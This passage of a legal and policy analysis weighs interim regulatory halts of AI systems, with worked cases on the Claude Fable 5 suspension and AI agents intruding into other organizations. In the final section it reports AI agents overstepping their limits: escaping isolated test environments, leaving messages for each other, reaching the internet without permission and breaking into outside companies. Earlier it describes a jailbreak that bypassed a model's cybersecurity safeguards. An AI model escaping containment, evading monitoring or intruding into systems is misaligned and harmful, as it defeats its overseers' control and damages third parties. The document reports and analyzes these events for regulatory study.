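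In its order, the Garante did not estimate what Italians would lose. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the order and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks increased. This suggests a sharp but brief loss of output for this group, though it doesn't measure the effect on other users. The increased use of evasion tools also suggests that many people continued to expose their data to the practices that worried the Garante, and that the order therefore prevented less harm than it appeared to.

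Later events make it hard to say whether the halt was right. The Garante finished its investigation in late 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The full review supported the halt if that review was the Garante's investigation, but the outcome is less clear if it was the court case, because annulling a fine does not establish that ChatGPT complied with the law in March 2023.

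Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could act alone against OpenAI in 2023 because the company had no office in the EU, so no other country's authority had the lead. OpenAI has since established itself in Ireland, so the Garante would now usually need the urgent procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR, which limits a provisional order to three months. It can still act alone against companies without an EU base, as it did in January 2025 when it ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

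In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority instead asked the country's High Court to restrict the social network X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend the practice, and it later made the commitment permanent, so the court never had to decide how strong the authority's case was or which side would suffer more.

### The Cologne court's refusal to stop Meta's training

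Meta planned to start training its AI on May 27, 2025, using the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. A consumer organization in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused four days before the training was due to begin.

On a summary review, the court found no violation of the GDPR or of the EU's rules for the largest digital platforms. Meta relied on its "legitimate interest" in training, a ground that applies only if the company's interest outweighs people's rights. The court thought it did because the posts were already public, users could object or make their accounts private, and Meta had no equally effective alternative that intruded less.

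The judges therefore weighed interests only to decide whether the training was lawful. They did not consider whether wrongly granting an injunction would be worse than wrongly refusing one, because they found no violation and so had no need to. An injunction granted in error would have delayed Meta's training by months, perhaps at great expense, while a mistaken refusal would have let Meta build people's posts into a model, from which they are very difficult to remove.

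An English judge following *American Cyanamid* would probably have found a serious question and gone on to that comparison. The German approach is reasonable when the parties agree on most of the facts and dispute the law, because a court can often settle a legal question quickly. It would work poorly for a warning that depends on unfinished tests.

### Grok's sexualized images

From late December 2025, people used Grok to turn photographs of real women and some children into sexualized images, which spread on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

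As a first step, the Commission ordered X on January 8, 2026, to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The order placed little burden on X and protected the evidence, but it did not help the people in the pictures. The next day, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, and within a week it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. On January 26, the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act and warned that it could impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok.

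In March, a court in Amsterdam went further and ordered xAI, the company that develops Grok, to stop generating sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it fails to comply. Offlimits, a Dutch organization that fights online sexual abuse, had shown that Grok could still produce such images despite the new safeguards.

That order is a good example of a narrow restriction because it did not affect Grok's other uses. It targeted a function with almost no lawful benefit, so the order's break-even probability was very low. The Commission's warning is harder to evaluate. It may have encouraged X to act, but X had announced its main changes before the proceedings began, and Offlimits found that those changes were incomplete.

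Legislators have since made such cases easier to prove. Since December 2, 2026, the Digital Omnibus has banned AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the system is meant for that purpose or if such images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The AI Office can therefore focus on whether the safeguards work, without arguing about how to value the harm.

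### The order to reopen WhatsApp

The Commission analyzed irreparable harm in more detail in a competition case. On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced a policy banning rival AI assistants from the interface businesses use to connect their software to WhatsApp. From January 15, 2026, only Meta's own assistant remained. In March, Meta readmitted rivals for a fee.

On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the two required findings. The first was that, at first sight, Meta dominated the market for consumer messaging apps and was abusing its position by closing an interface it had previously left open. The fee was in practice equivalent to a ban. The second was that there was an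 urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, because the market for AI assistants was at a stage when newcomers could still challenge large companies.

Teresa Ribera, who heads the EU's competition policy, warned in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that a later decision might not repair the damage. By then, she said, the market could have "tipped", meaning that one company's lead had become too large for others to overcome. The Commission could still fine Meta in 2029, but a fine would not revive companies that had already closed.

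Ribera also addressed the burden on Meta, noting that the order only required it to return to what it had been doing until January, not to build anything new. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports Meta's further complaint that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Ribera's answer addresses the engineering burden better than the lost fees.

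The order came almost eight months after Meta introduced the policy and nearly five months after it shut rivals out. According to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures*, competition authorities in Italy and Brazil had already secured exemptions for their own countries. The Commission had last used this power in 2019. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* attributes the Commission's reluctance to use it largely to a perception that the legal threshold is hard to meet.

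Meta appealed in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission has lost this kind of dispute before. In 2001 it ordered IMS Health, which sold data on pharmaceutical sales, to license its copyrighted map of German sales districts to competitors. A judge suspended the order, partly because licensing might change the market in ways that would be hard to reverse if IMS won. Meta's position is weaker than IMS's in one respect, because Meta previously gave rivals the access it now has to restore.

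The WhatsApp order keeps products available, so it offers limited guidance on halting a model. But the regulator acted to preserve the value of its own final decision, which is Bray's main justification for a preliminary injunction. The same reasoning would support delaying the publication of a model's weights.

Other parts of the reasoning don't apply to AI models. Everyone knew what Meta's policy was, and the dispute was about whether it was legal and how it affected the market. People often disagree about what a dangerous model does. Meta could also return to the previous situation easily, whereas withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks have used for a year may be very disruptive. The order may last until June 2029. Three years may be tolerable for an order that keeps a service open, but few AI models stay in use that long, so a halt of that length would amount to a permanent ban.

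### Whether decision-makers weighed the harms

European authorities have based their decisions mostly on whether the conduct was legal. The Garante listed violations without estimating the harm a shutdown would cause. The Cologne court ended its analysis once it found no violation. The Commission came closest to a comparison in the WhatsApp case, but Ribera's account discusses whether the burden on Meta was disproportionate without weighing that burden against the expected harm to competition.

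Relying on legality is sensible when legislators have already weighed the harms, as with the ban on sexual images made without consent. It works less well when a rule covers both trivial and serious violations. Suppose an authority is 90% sure that a chatbot's privacy notice is unlawful. Leaving the chatbot running during the review would do €1 million of harm if the authority is right, and halting it would do €20 million if the authority is wrong. The expected cost is €0.9 million for continuing and €2 million for halting, so the authority should order a better notice and leave the chatbot running.

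An official could also fail to halt a deployment when halting has the lower expected cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer has failed to control a systemic risk, and continuing would do €1 billion of harm if it has. If a wrongful halt again costs €20 million, the expected cost is €100 million for continuing and €18 million for halting. Yet the official might decide that a 10% chance is too low for a prima facie finding of an infringement.

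The Commission could reduce both problems without new legislation by publishing guidance. The guidance could explain that a prima facie finding requires a credible case rather than a probable one, and that every interim order will include estimates of the harm it should prevent and the benefits it will interrupt. Those benefits may be small for a new model that nobody in the EU uses yet. When many businesses already depend on a model, the estimates would often justify restricting a single function rather than recalling the model.

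## Worked case: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw a frontier model for the first time. The order lasted 18 days, and officials and the company gave conflicting accounts of the danger that prompted it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Anyone could use Fable 5, which relied on classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

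Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

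The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. At 5:21 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived. It prohibited the company from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without an export license, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

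Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26, allowing more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, published the government's account on June 13. *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (Tom's Hardware) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both sides had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he declined. *A Kill Switch for Frontier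 AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization they linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any such threat.

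Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says the technique revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and others had helped attack the safeguards before launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. The source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

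Neither account is independent. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong interest in playing down the danger. It first mentioned only that the model had identified vulnerabilities, then added in its June 30 account that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit one. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check whether it had evidence beyond Amazon's report.

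Amazon's role makes the warning more credible, because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a halt. But its report is mainly evidence that a bypass existed, which nobody denied. The dispute was about what an attacker could gain from the bypass.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives a good reason to take the officials' concern seriously. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so if attackers could easily bypass them, Fable 5 might pose the same danger. This argument depends on how easy the bypass was and how much of the model's ability it unlocked.

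### Applying the error-cost rule on June 12

AISI had also given officials reason to worry. On June 9, the leader of its testing team wrote that the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). The testers got harmful answers to single questions within hours. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps in a row.

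A bypass alone is weak evidence that a model is unusually dangerous. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. If testers can find a bypass in both acceptable and unacceptable models, finding one barely changes the odds that a particular model is unacceptable. Officials needed to know whether this bypass was broad or narrow, and whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

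The following figures are illustrative. Suppose there was a 40% chance that a full review would find Fable 5's safeguards inadequate, and a wrongful withdrawal would cost $20 million a day. If the review did find them inadequate, a broad bypass would cause $100 million of harm a day and a narrow one $60 million. Withdrawal would prevent all of this harm if no other model could give attackers the same help, but only 5% of it if they could switch to another model.

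| What the bypass provides | Harm a withdrawal prevents per day | Expected daily cost of continuing | Expected daily cost of halting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad help, unavailable elsewhere (officials' account) | $100 million | $40 million | $12 million | Halt |
| Narrow help, unavailable elsewhere | $60 million | $24 million | $12 million | Halt |
| Broad help, available elsewhere | $5 million | $2 million | $12 million | Continue |
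| Narrow help, available elsewhere (Anthropic's account) | $3 million | $1.2 million | $12 million | Continue |

With these numbers, the decision to halt depends on whether other models could do the same, not on the breadth of the bypass. The results are also the same if the regulator counts the $20 million as lost even when the halt is justified. The last two rows probably overstate the case for halting, because reviewers would be less likely to rule against a model that added so little risk.

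Officials could not be sure which row was correct. Suppose they thought the bypass was narrow and gave Anthropic's claim about other models an even chance of being true. A withdrawal would then prevent an average of $31.5 million of harm a day, so the expected daily costs would be nearly equal, at $12.6 million for continuing and $12 million for halting.

The disputed fact was also quick to check. Anthropic told officials on June 12 that other models could do the same, and a tester with Amazon's report could have given those models the same tasks, probably within a day or two. Leaving Fable 5 running during that test would have been about as reasonable as halting it. But if the test had confirmed Anthropic's claim, each further day of the halt would have added about $11 million to the expected cost. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter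 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so it did not require officials to reconsider once they had the result.

### Applying the courts' tests

Commerce did not need a judge's approval. Suppose that it had, and that a statute allowed courts to stop models with unacceptable safeguards.

A court that requires likely success would refuse the injunction because a 40% chance is too low. It would refuse under either side's account, so the government could lose without the judge considering whether other models gave attackers the same help. Evidence that officials kept secret might have raised the probability above 50%, but they would have had to show it to the judge.

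A court in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, would apply the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale. Amazon's report and AISI's tests would probably raise a serious question. On the officials' account, the harms favor a halt by five to one, which may be enough to tip the balance sharply. The government would still have to show that irreparable harm was likely. It disclosed no attack, and Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, so a judge might well have refused to order a halt. On Anthropic's account, the balance favors leaving the model running, and the request would clearly fail.

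A judge might have deferred to officials on national security, as the Supreme Court deferred to the Navy in *Winter*. That deference could justify granting a borderline request, but the result would then depend on trusting officials whose evidence the public could not see.

### Whether a narrower order was available

The order was written more narrowly than a complete withdrawal, allowing US citizens and permanent residents to keep using the models, but in practice everyone lost access. Nationality was also a poor guide to danger, since an American criminal could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. Meanwhile, SiliconANGLE reports, the British politician Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

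Commerce could have exempted trusted users of Mythos 5 from the start. These users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards gave them little they didn't have. Officials had a separate concern about who was receiving Mythos, but Herrera and Nolan report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations some weeks earlier, before Anthropic added about 50 more. Commerce could have limited access to the organizations it still trusted, much as it did two weeks later. Security teams would have kept a tool for repairing software during the dispute.

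The obvious alternative for Fable 5 was to disable its cybersecurity functions. Suppose this would have prevented $90 million of the $100 million in daily harm on the officials' account, at a cost of $3 million a day. Withdrawing the whole model would have prevented another $10 million and cost another $17 million, so it would have been worthwhile only if the probability was above 63%. At 40%, officials should have chosen the narrower measure even if their account of the danger was correct.

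That result depends on the restriction working, and Amazon had just shown that the existing filter could fail. If a hastily built block would prevent only half the harm, complete withdrawal becomes worthwhile above 25%. It would then have made sense to withdraw Fable 5 until someone had tested a better block.

The dispute over Anthropic's refusal affects which narrower measures were available, though not how dangerous the bypass was. A filter is useful only if the developer will install it. If Amodei rejected any change, as Sacks said, officials may have had no effective narrower measure for Fable 5 that evening. If Anthropic was willing to work on a fix, officials could have ordered a temporary block with a deadline for testing the fix. The public evidence does not settle which is true. In either case, officials could have exempted trusted users of Mythos 5.

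### What later testing found

Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities.

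These are the company's own tests, but some outside experts reached a similar conclusion. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report, which Anthropic had given her, and called for the controls to be lifted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they argued models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". Some caution is warranted because many security professionals use these models at work and want to keep them. But other researchers can easily test the claim, and the government has not published a contrary result.

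The comparison shows that the outputs in Amazon's report added little risk, but a more skilled attacker might have used the same technique to obtain something worse. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30. However, AISI had earlier made progress toward one, which is a reason not to treat the comparison as proof that the safeguards were adequate.

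Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris later criticized "trigger-happy guardrails" for obstructing defenders while software flaws went unfixed. If the bypass added almost no risk, blocking it prevents little harm, and users have to deal with the false alarms for as long as the classifier stays in place.

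Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they did rate the old safeguards that highly, the case for the halt is considerably weaker. But this is the company's summary of their opinion, and a strong safeguard can still have a serious gap.

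### A wrong result or a bad decision

Later evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that the halt was wrongful. There was no formal full review. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, but the version it approved had the new classifier. The 737 MAX also returned to service with changes, but those addressed problems that had contributed to two fatal crashes. Anthropic's classifier blocked something that, on the available evidence, much weaker models could already do.

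A wrongful halt can still be a reasonable decision. In the illustration, a 40% chance of condemnation justifies a halt on the officials' account, although 60% of such halts would be wrongful. Officials had a report from a credible source and AISI's public warning, and they believed the developer was dismissing the problem. Given that information, a short halt while someone tested other models was defensible.

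The June 12 order is harder to defend because of its scope and duration. It shut out Mythos users whom the government had already approved, it had no expiry date, and the letter did not specify what would end it. Officials could have avoided all three faults without knowing whether the warning was correct. A later attack using the bypass would have made the halt look wise, but it would not have justified cutting off approved users.

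A good outcome would not show that Anthropic had acted well. If Amodei did refuse to pause Fable 5 or change it, he relied on the company's own assessment of a risk that other people would bear. Anthropic turned out to have good evidence that the bypass added little, but its position would have been stronger if it had offered a temporary block and asked for an independent comparison.

### Whether Commerce had the legal authority

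Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export and takes effect without a public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

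The central legal question is whether someone who sends a prompt to a model on Anthropic's servers has received an export. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the model's weights would fit the rule fairly well, but ordinary users never receive the weights.

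Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer that helps someone build hacking tools might qualify. But to justify banning all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing controls had not traditionally covered it.

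Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney's analysis, found the government's case persuasive because export controls have long covered intangible technology, and stopping a possible export before arguing about the technical merits is cautious. This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, but it assumes that access to the model is an export.

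Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that assumption and concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". Commerce has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government might reply that users can partly copy a model by training another one on its answers. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs.

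The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses connected with specified countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered nationals of every foreign country, and the letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models supported. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have sometimes treated published code as protected speech.

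These commentators' arguments differ less than their conclusions. Most of the arguments support some control over the weights, and Rozenshtein also doubted whether remote use is an export. He wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he could not assess the regulation it cited. The mismatch between that regulation and a worldwide ban is a good reason to think the order went further than the law allowed, even if Commerce could have restricted some users.

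A Texas-sized legal question would normally go to a court, but Anthropic complied and negotiated.

A customer sued instead. Legion LegalTech, a US company whose developers work in Canada, filed suit on June 23 and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026) quotes the company describing its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Commerce lifted the order a week after the filing, which left little for an injunction to stop.

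### Notice, reasons and review

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's source described a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. The source also said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. Even by the officials' account, Anthropic had less than a day to respond to the government's concern about the bypass.

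A short deadline can be justified in an emergency, but it makes written reasons and a prompt hearing afterward more important. News Times reports that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. A restraining order issued without notice would have come with written reasons and a 14-day limit. Anthropic had no written reasons to challenge, and most users waited 18 days.

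Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the process before a House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. When members asked who had analyzed the model, he pointed to CAISI, which is also part of Commerce. The account does not show whether CAISI had assessed the bypass before June 12.

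Skipping interagency review saves time, and the State, Defense and Energy departments might not have agreed on anything by that evening. But they could have reviewed the order over the following days. Other agencies might have asked sooner about allied hospitals or the security teams that used Mythos 5, or asked whether rival models had the same ability.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of the missing information on June 18. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces their questions about what evidence Commerce required, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in one of the statutes it cited. Three of the four sponsored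 the emergency-powers bills that followed in July.

Whether similar models should be treated alike was also unresolved. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That distinction is sound if the bypass unlocked Mythos's strongest abilities, but not if it unlocked only abilities that rival models offered openly. The Cato Institute argued that if the government really believed such restrictions were lawful and necessary, it should also restrict other models with similar capabilities.

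Singling out one company also raised suspicions of retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. Hegseth's comment does not show why Lutnick acted. Published reasons and a comparison with rival models would have made it easier to tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment.

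The terms for lifting the order let the government impose another. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the June 30 letter commits Anthropic to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if "circumstances change".

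A regulator needs the power to respond to new evidence. But the letter does not define a change of circumstances or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal, and the detailed terms of the commitments are not public, so Anthropic cannot tell which jailbreak would bring the controls back, and its customers cannot judge how much to rely on its models. A better letter would have allowed a new halt only if testers showed that a bypass gave attackers substantial help they could not get elsewhere. It would also have given Anthropic a fixed period to respond, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

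The threat of another order may also influence developers that never receive one. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing models before release. On the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, at the government's request. When a developer delays a release because of a request, there is no order to challenge, and nobody has to estimate the harm the delay causes or prevents.

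## Worked case: AI agents that enter other organizations' systems

The dispute over Fable 5 was about what attackers might do with a model. When an agent enters another organization's computers on its own, investigators can often prove from logs what it did, but not whether it will do so again. A regulator therefore needs to estimate both the probability that the agent did what was reported and the probability that it would cause serious harm before the review ends if it isn't paused.

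Suppose investigators are certain that one agent broke into an outside company. Engineers have since closed the connection it used, so the chance of another break-in during the review is only 3%. A second agent is accused of a break-in, and the accusation has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, the agent has a 50% chance of breaking in again, and if it is false, the agent is harmless, so the overall chance of a break-in is 20%. If a break-in by either agent would do the same harm, and halting either would cause the same disruption, the case for halting the second agent is much stronger, even though the accusation against it is unproven.

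A court also has to decide whether the conduct was unlawful, which was the main dispute in the first major US ruling on an AI shopping agent.

### Amazon's injunction against Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity, an AI company, released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon for the user. The agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions for its next step. Amazon had told Perplexity not to let its agents into the store. Comet did not identify itself as an agent, which made it hard for Amazon to block. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law, and at the same time requested a preliminary injunction.

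Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, granted the injunction on March 9, 2026, after indicating that it was a close call. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) describes her reasoning. The Ninth Circuit disagreed with her on every factor and reversed her decision on August 4 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Smith.

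| Factor | Trial court, March | Appeals court, August |
|---|---|---|
| Likely success | Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's | The customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers |
| Irreparable harm | Perplexity would continue the unauthorized access | Amazon had only weak evidence of harm |
| Balance of hardships | Comet still worked on other sites, and illegal conduct deserves little protection | An injunction would needlessly burden a product that was probably lawful |
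| Public interest | Protecting computers from unauthorized access | Consumer choice and the development of a new technology |

On the merits, Smith relied on the wording of the anti-hacking law, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. He reasoned that the agent is a tool, not a person, and that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. He also worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary customers who use the agent into criminals.

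Amazon's evidence of harm was thin. Its witnesses said the agent might not choose the best price or delivery option, which Smith considered too abstract. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy calls Chesney's findings on the other factors "thin and largely circular." Chesney treated continued access that was probably illegal as the irreparable harm. Smith examined the evidence of harm more closely, but he too derived the last two factors mostly from his view of the merits. Under the error-cost rule, the weak evidence of harm would have mattered even if Amazon had a 50% chance of success on the merits, because Amazon would still have needed to show that it stood to lose more than Perplexity did.

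The scope of Chesney's order was mostly sensible. It kept Perplexity's agents out of password-protected Amazon accounts and did not restrict the rest of Comet. But it also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon customer data it had collected, which no later ruling could undo. An order to lock the data away until trial would have protected customers while leaving open whether the data should be destroyed.

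Judge Chesney did not require Amazon to post a bond. Perplexity had asked for $1 billion, based on the value of the whole company, and she found too little information to estimate its losses from Amazon shopping alone. The injunction never took effect because she suspended it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then kept it on hold during the appeal. Without those holds, the order would have shut Perplexity out of Amazon accounts for about 20 weeks, and Perplexity would have had no bond from which to recover its losses.

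This case offers limited guidance on more autonomous agents. Smith confined the ruling to the anti-hacking laws and to the way Comet's agent worked, and left open whether a developer that had more control over its agent might be liable. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the result might differ for an agent that contacts another company's servers without going through the user's device. The agents that broke into companies in 2026 were doing tasks their developers had set, with no customer involved.

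### What the developers knew and what they stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, after the company had missed earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff opened an investigation, closed one route and rebuilt the affected system. The leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the messages, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents were online again, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face.

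Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. The company began stopping the test runs that day and connected the alarm to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. It also locked away the unreleased research model that had done most of the damage, and paused reinforcement-learning training for its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol available to the public, although that model had also taken part in the intrusion.

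Resuming testing in early July was a more serious mistake than failing to foresee the first escape. Keeping the tests stopped until someone had tried to defeat the repairs would have done little harm. OpenAI has since moved toward this approach with a rule that, after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is reasonable when a pause does little harm.

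OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs of a problem. It identified three incidents the next day and published them on July 30. The two victims it had been able to reach had not noticed the incidents.

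Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. By August 31, it had resumed most of that training. It had also resumed cybersecurity testing, with stronger isolation and a monitor that can block an agent's actions. After discovering a fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

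Anthropic's explanation changed during the investigation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. On September 9, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. A regulator who relied on the July account might have underestimated the chance of recurrence.

Meta also confirmed an incident in August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside company that tests models, according to Gold in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the developers in late July, about seven weeks before Google's confirmation, and had since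 fixed all known problems on its side.

No authority appears to have ordered a halt over any of these incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act was only a bill, and the European Commission's spokesman mentioned the power to recall models but did not invoke it. An August 7 letter to Meta, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure. It did not address how to decide whether an existing test program or model should stop in the meantime.

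### One incident at three levels

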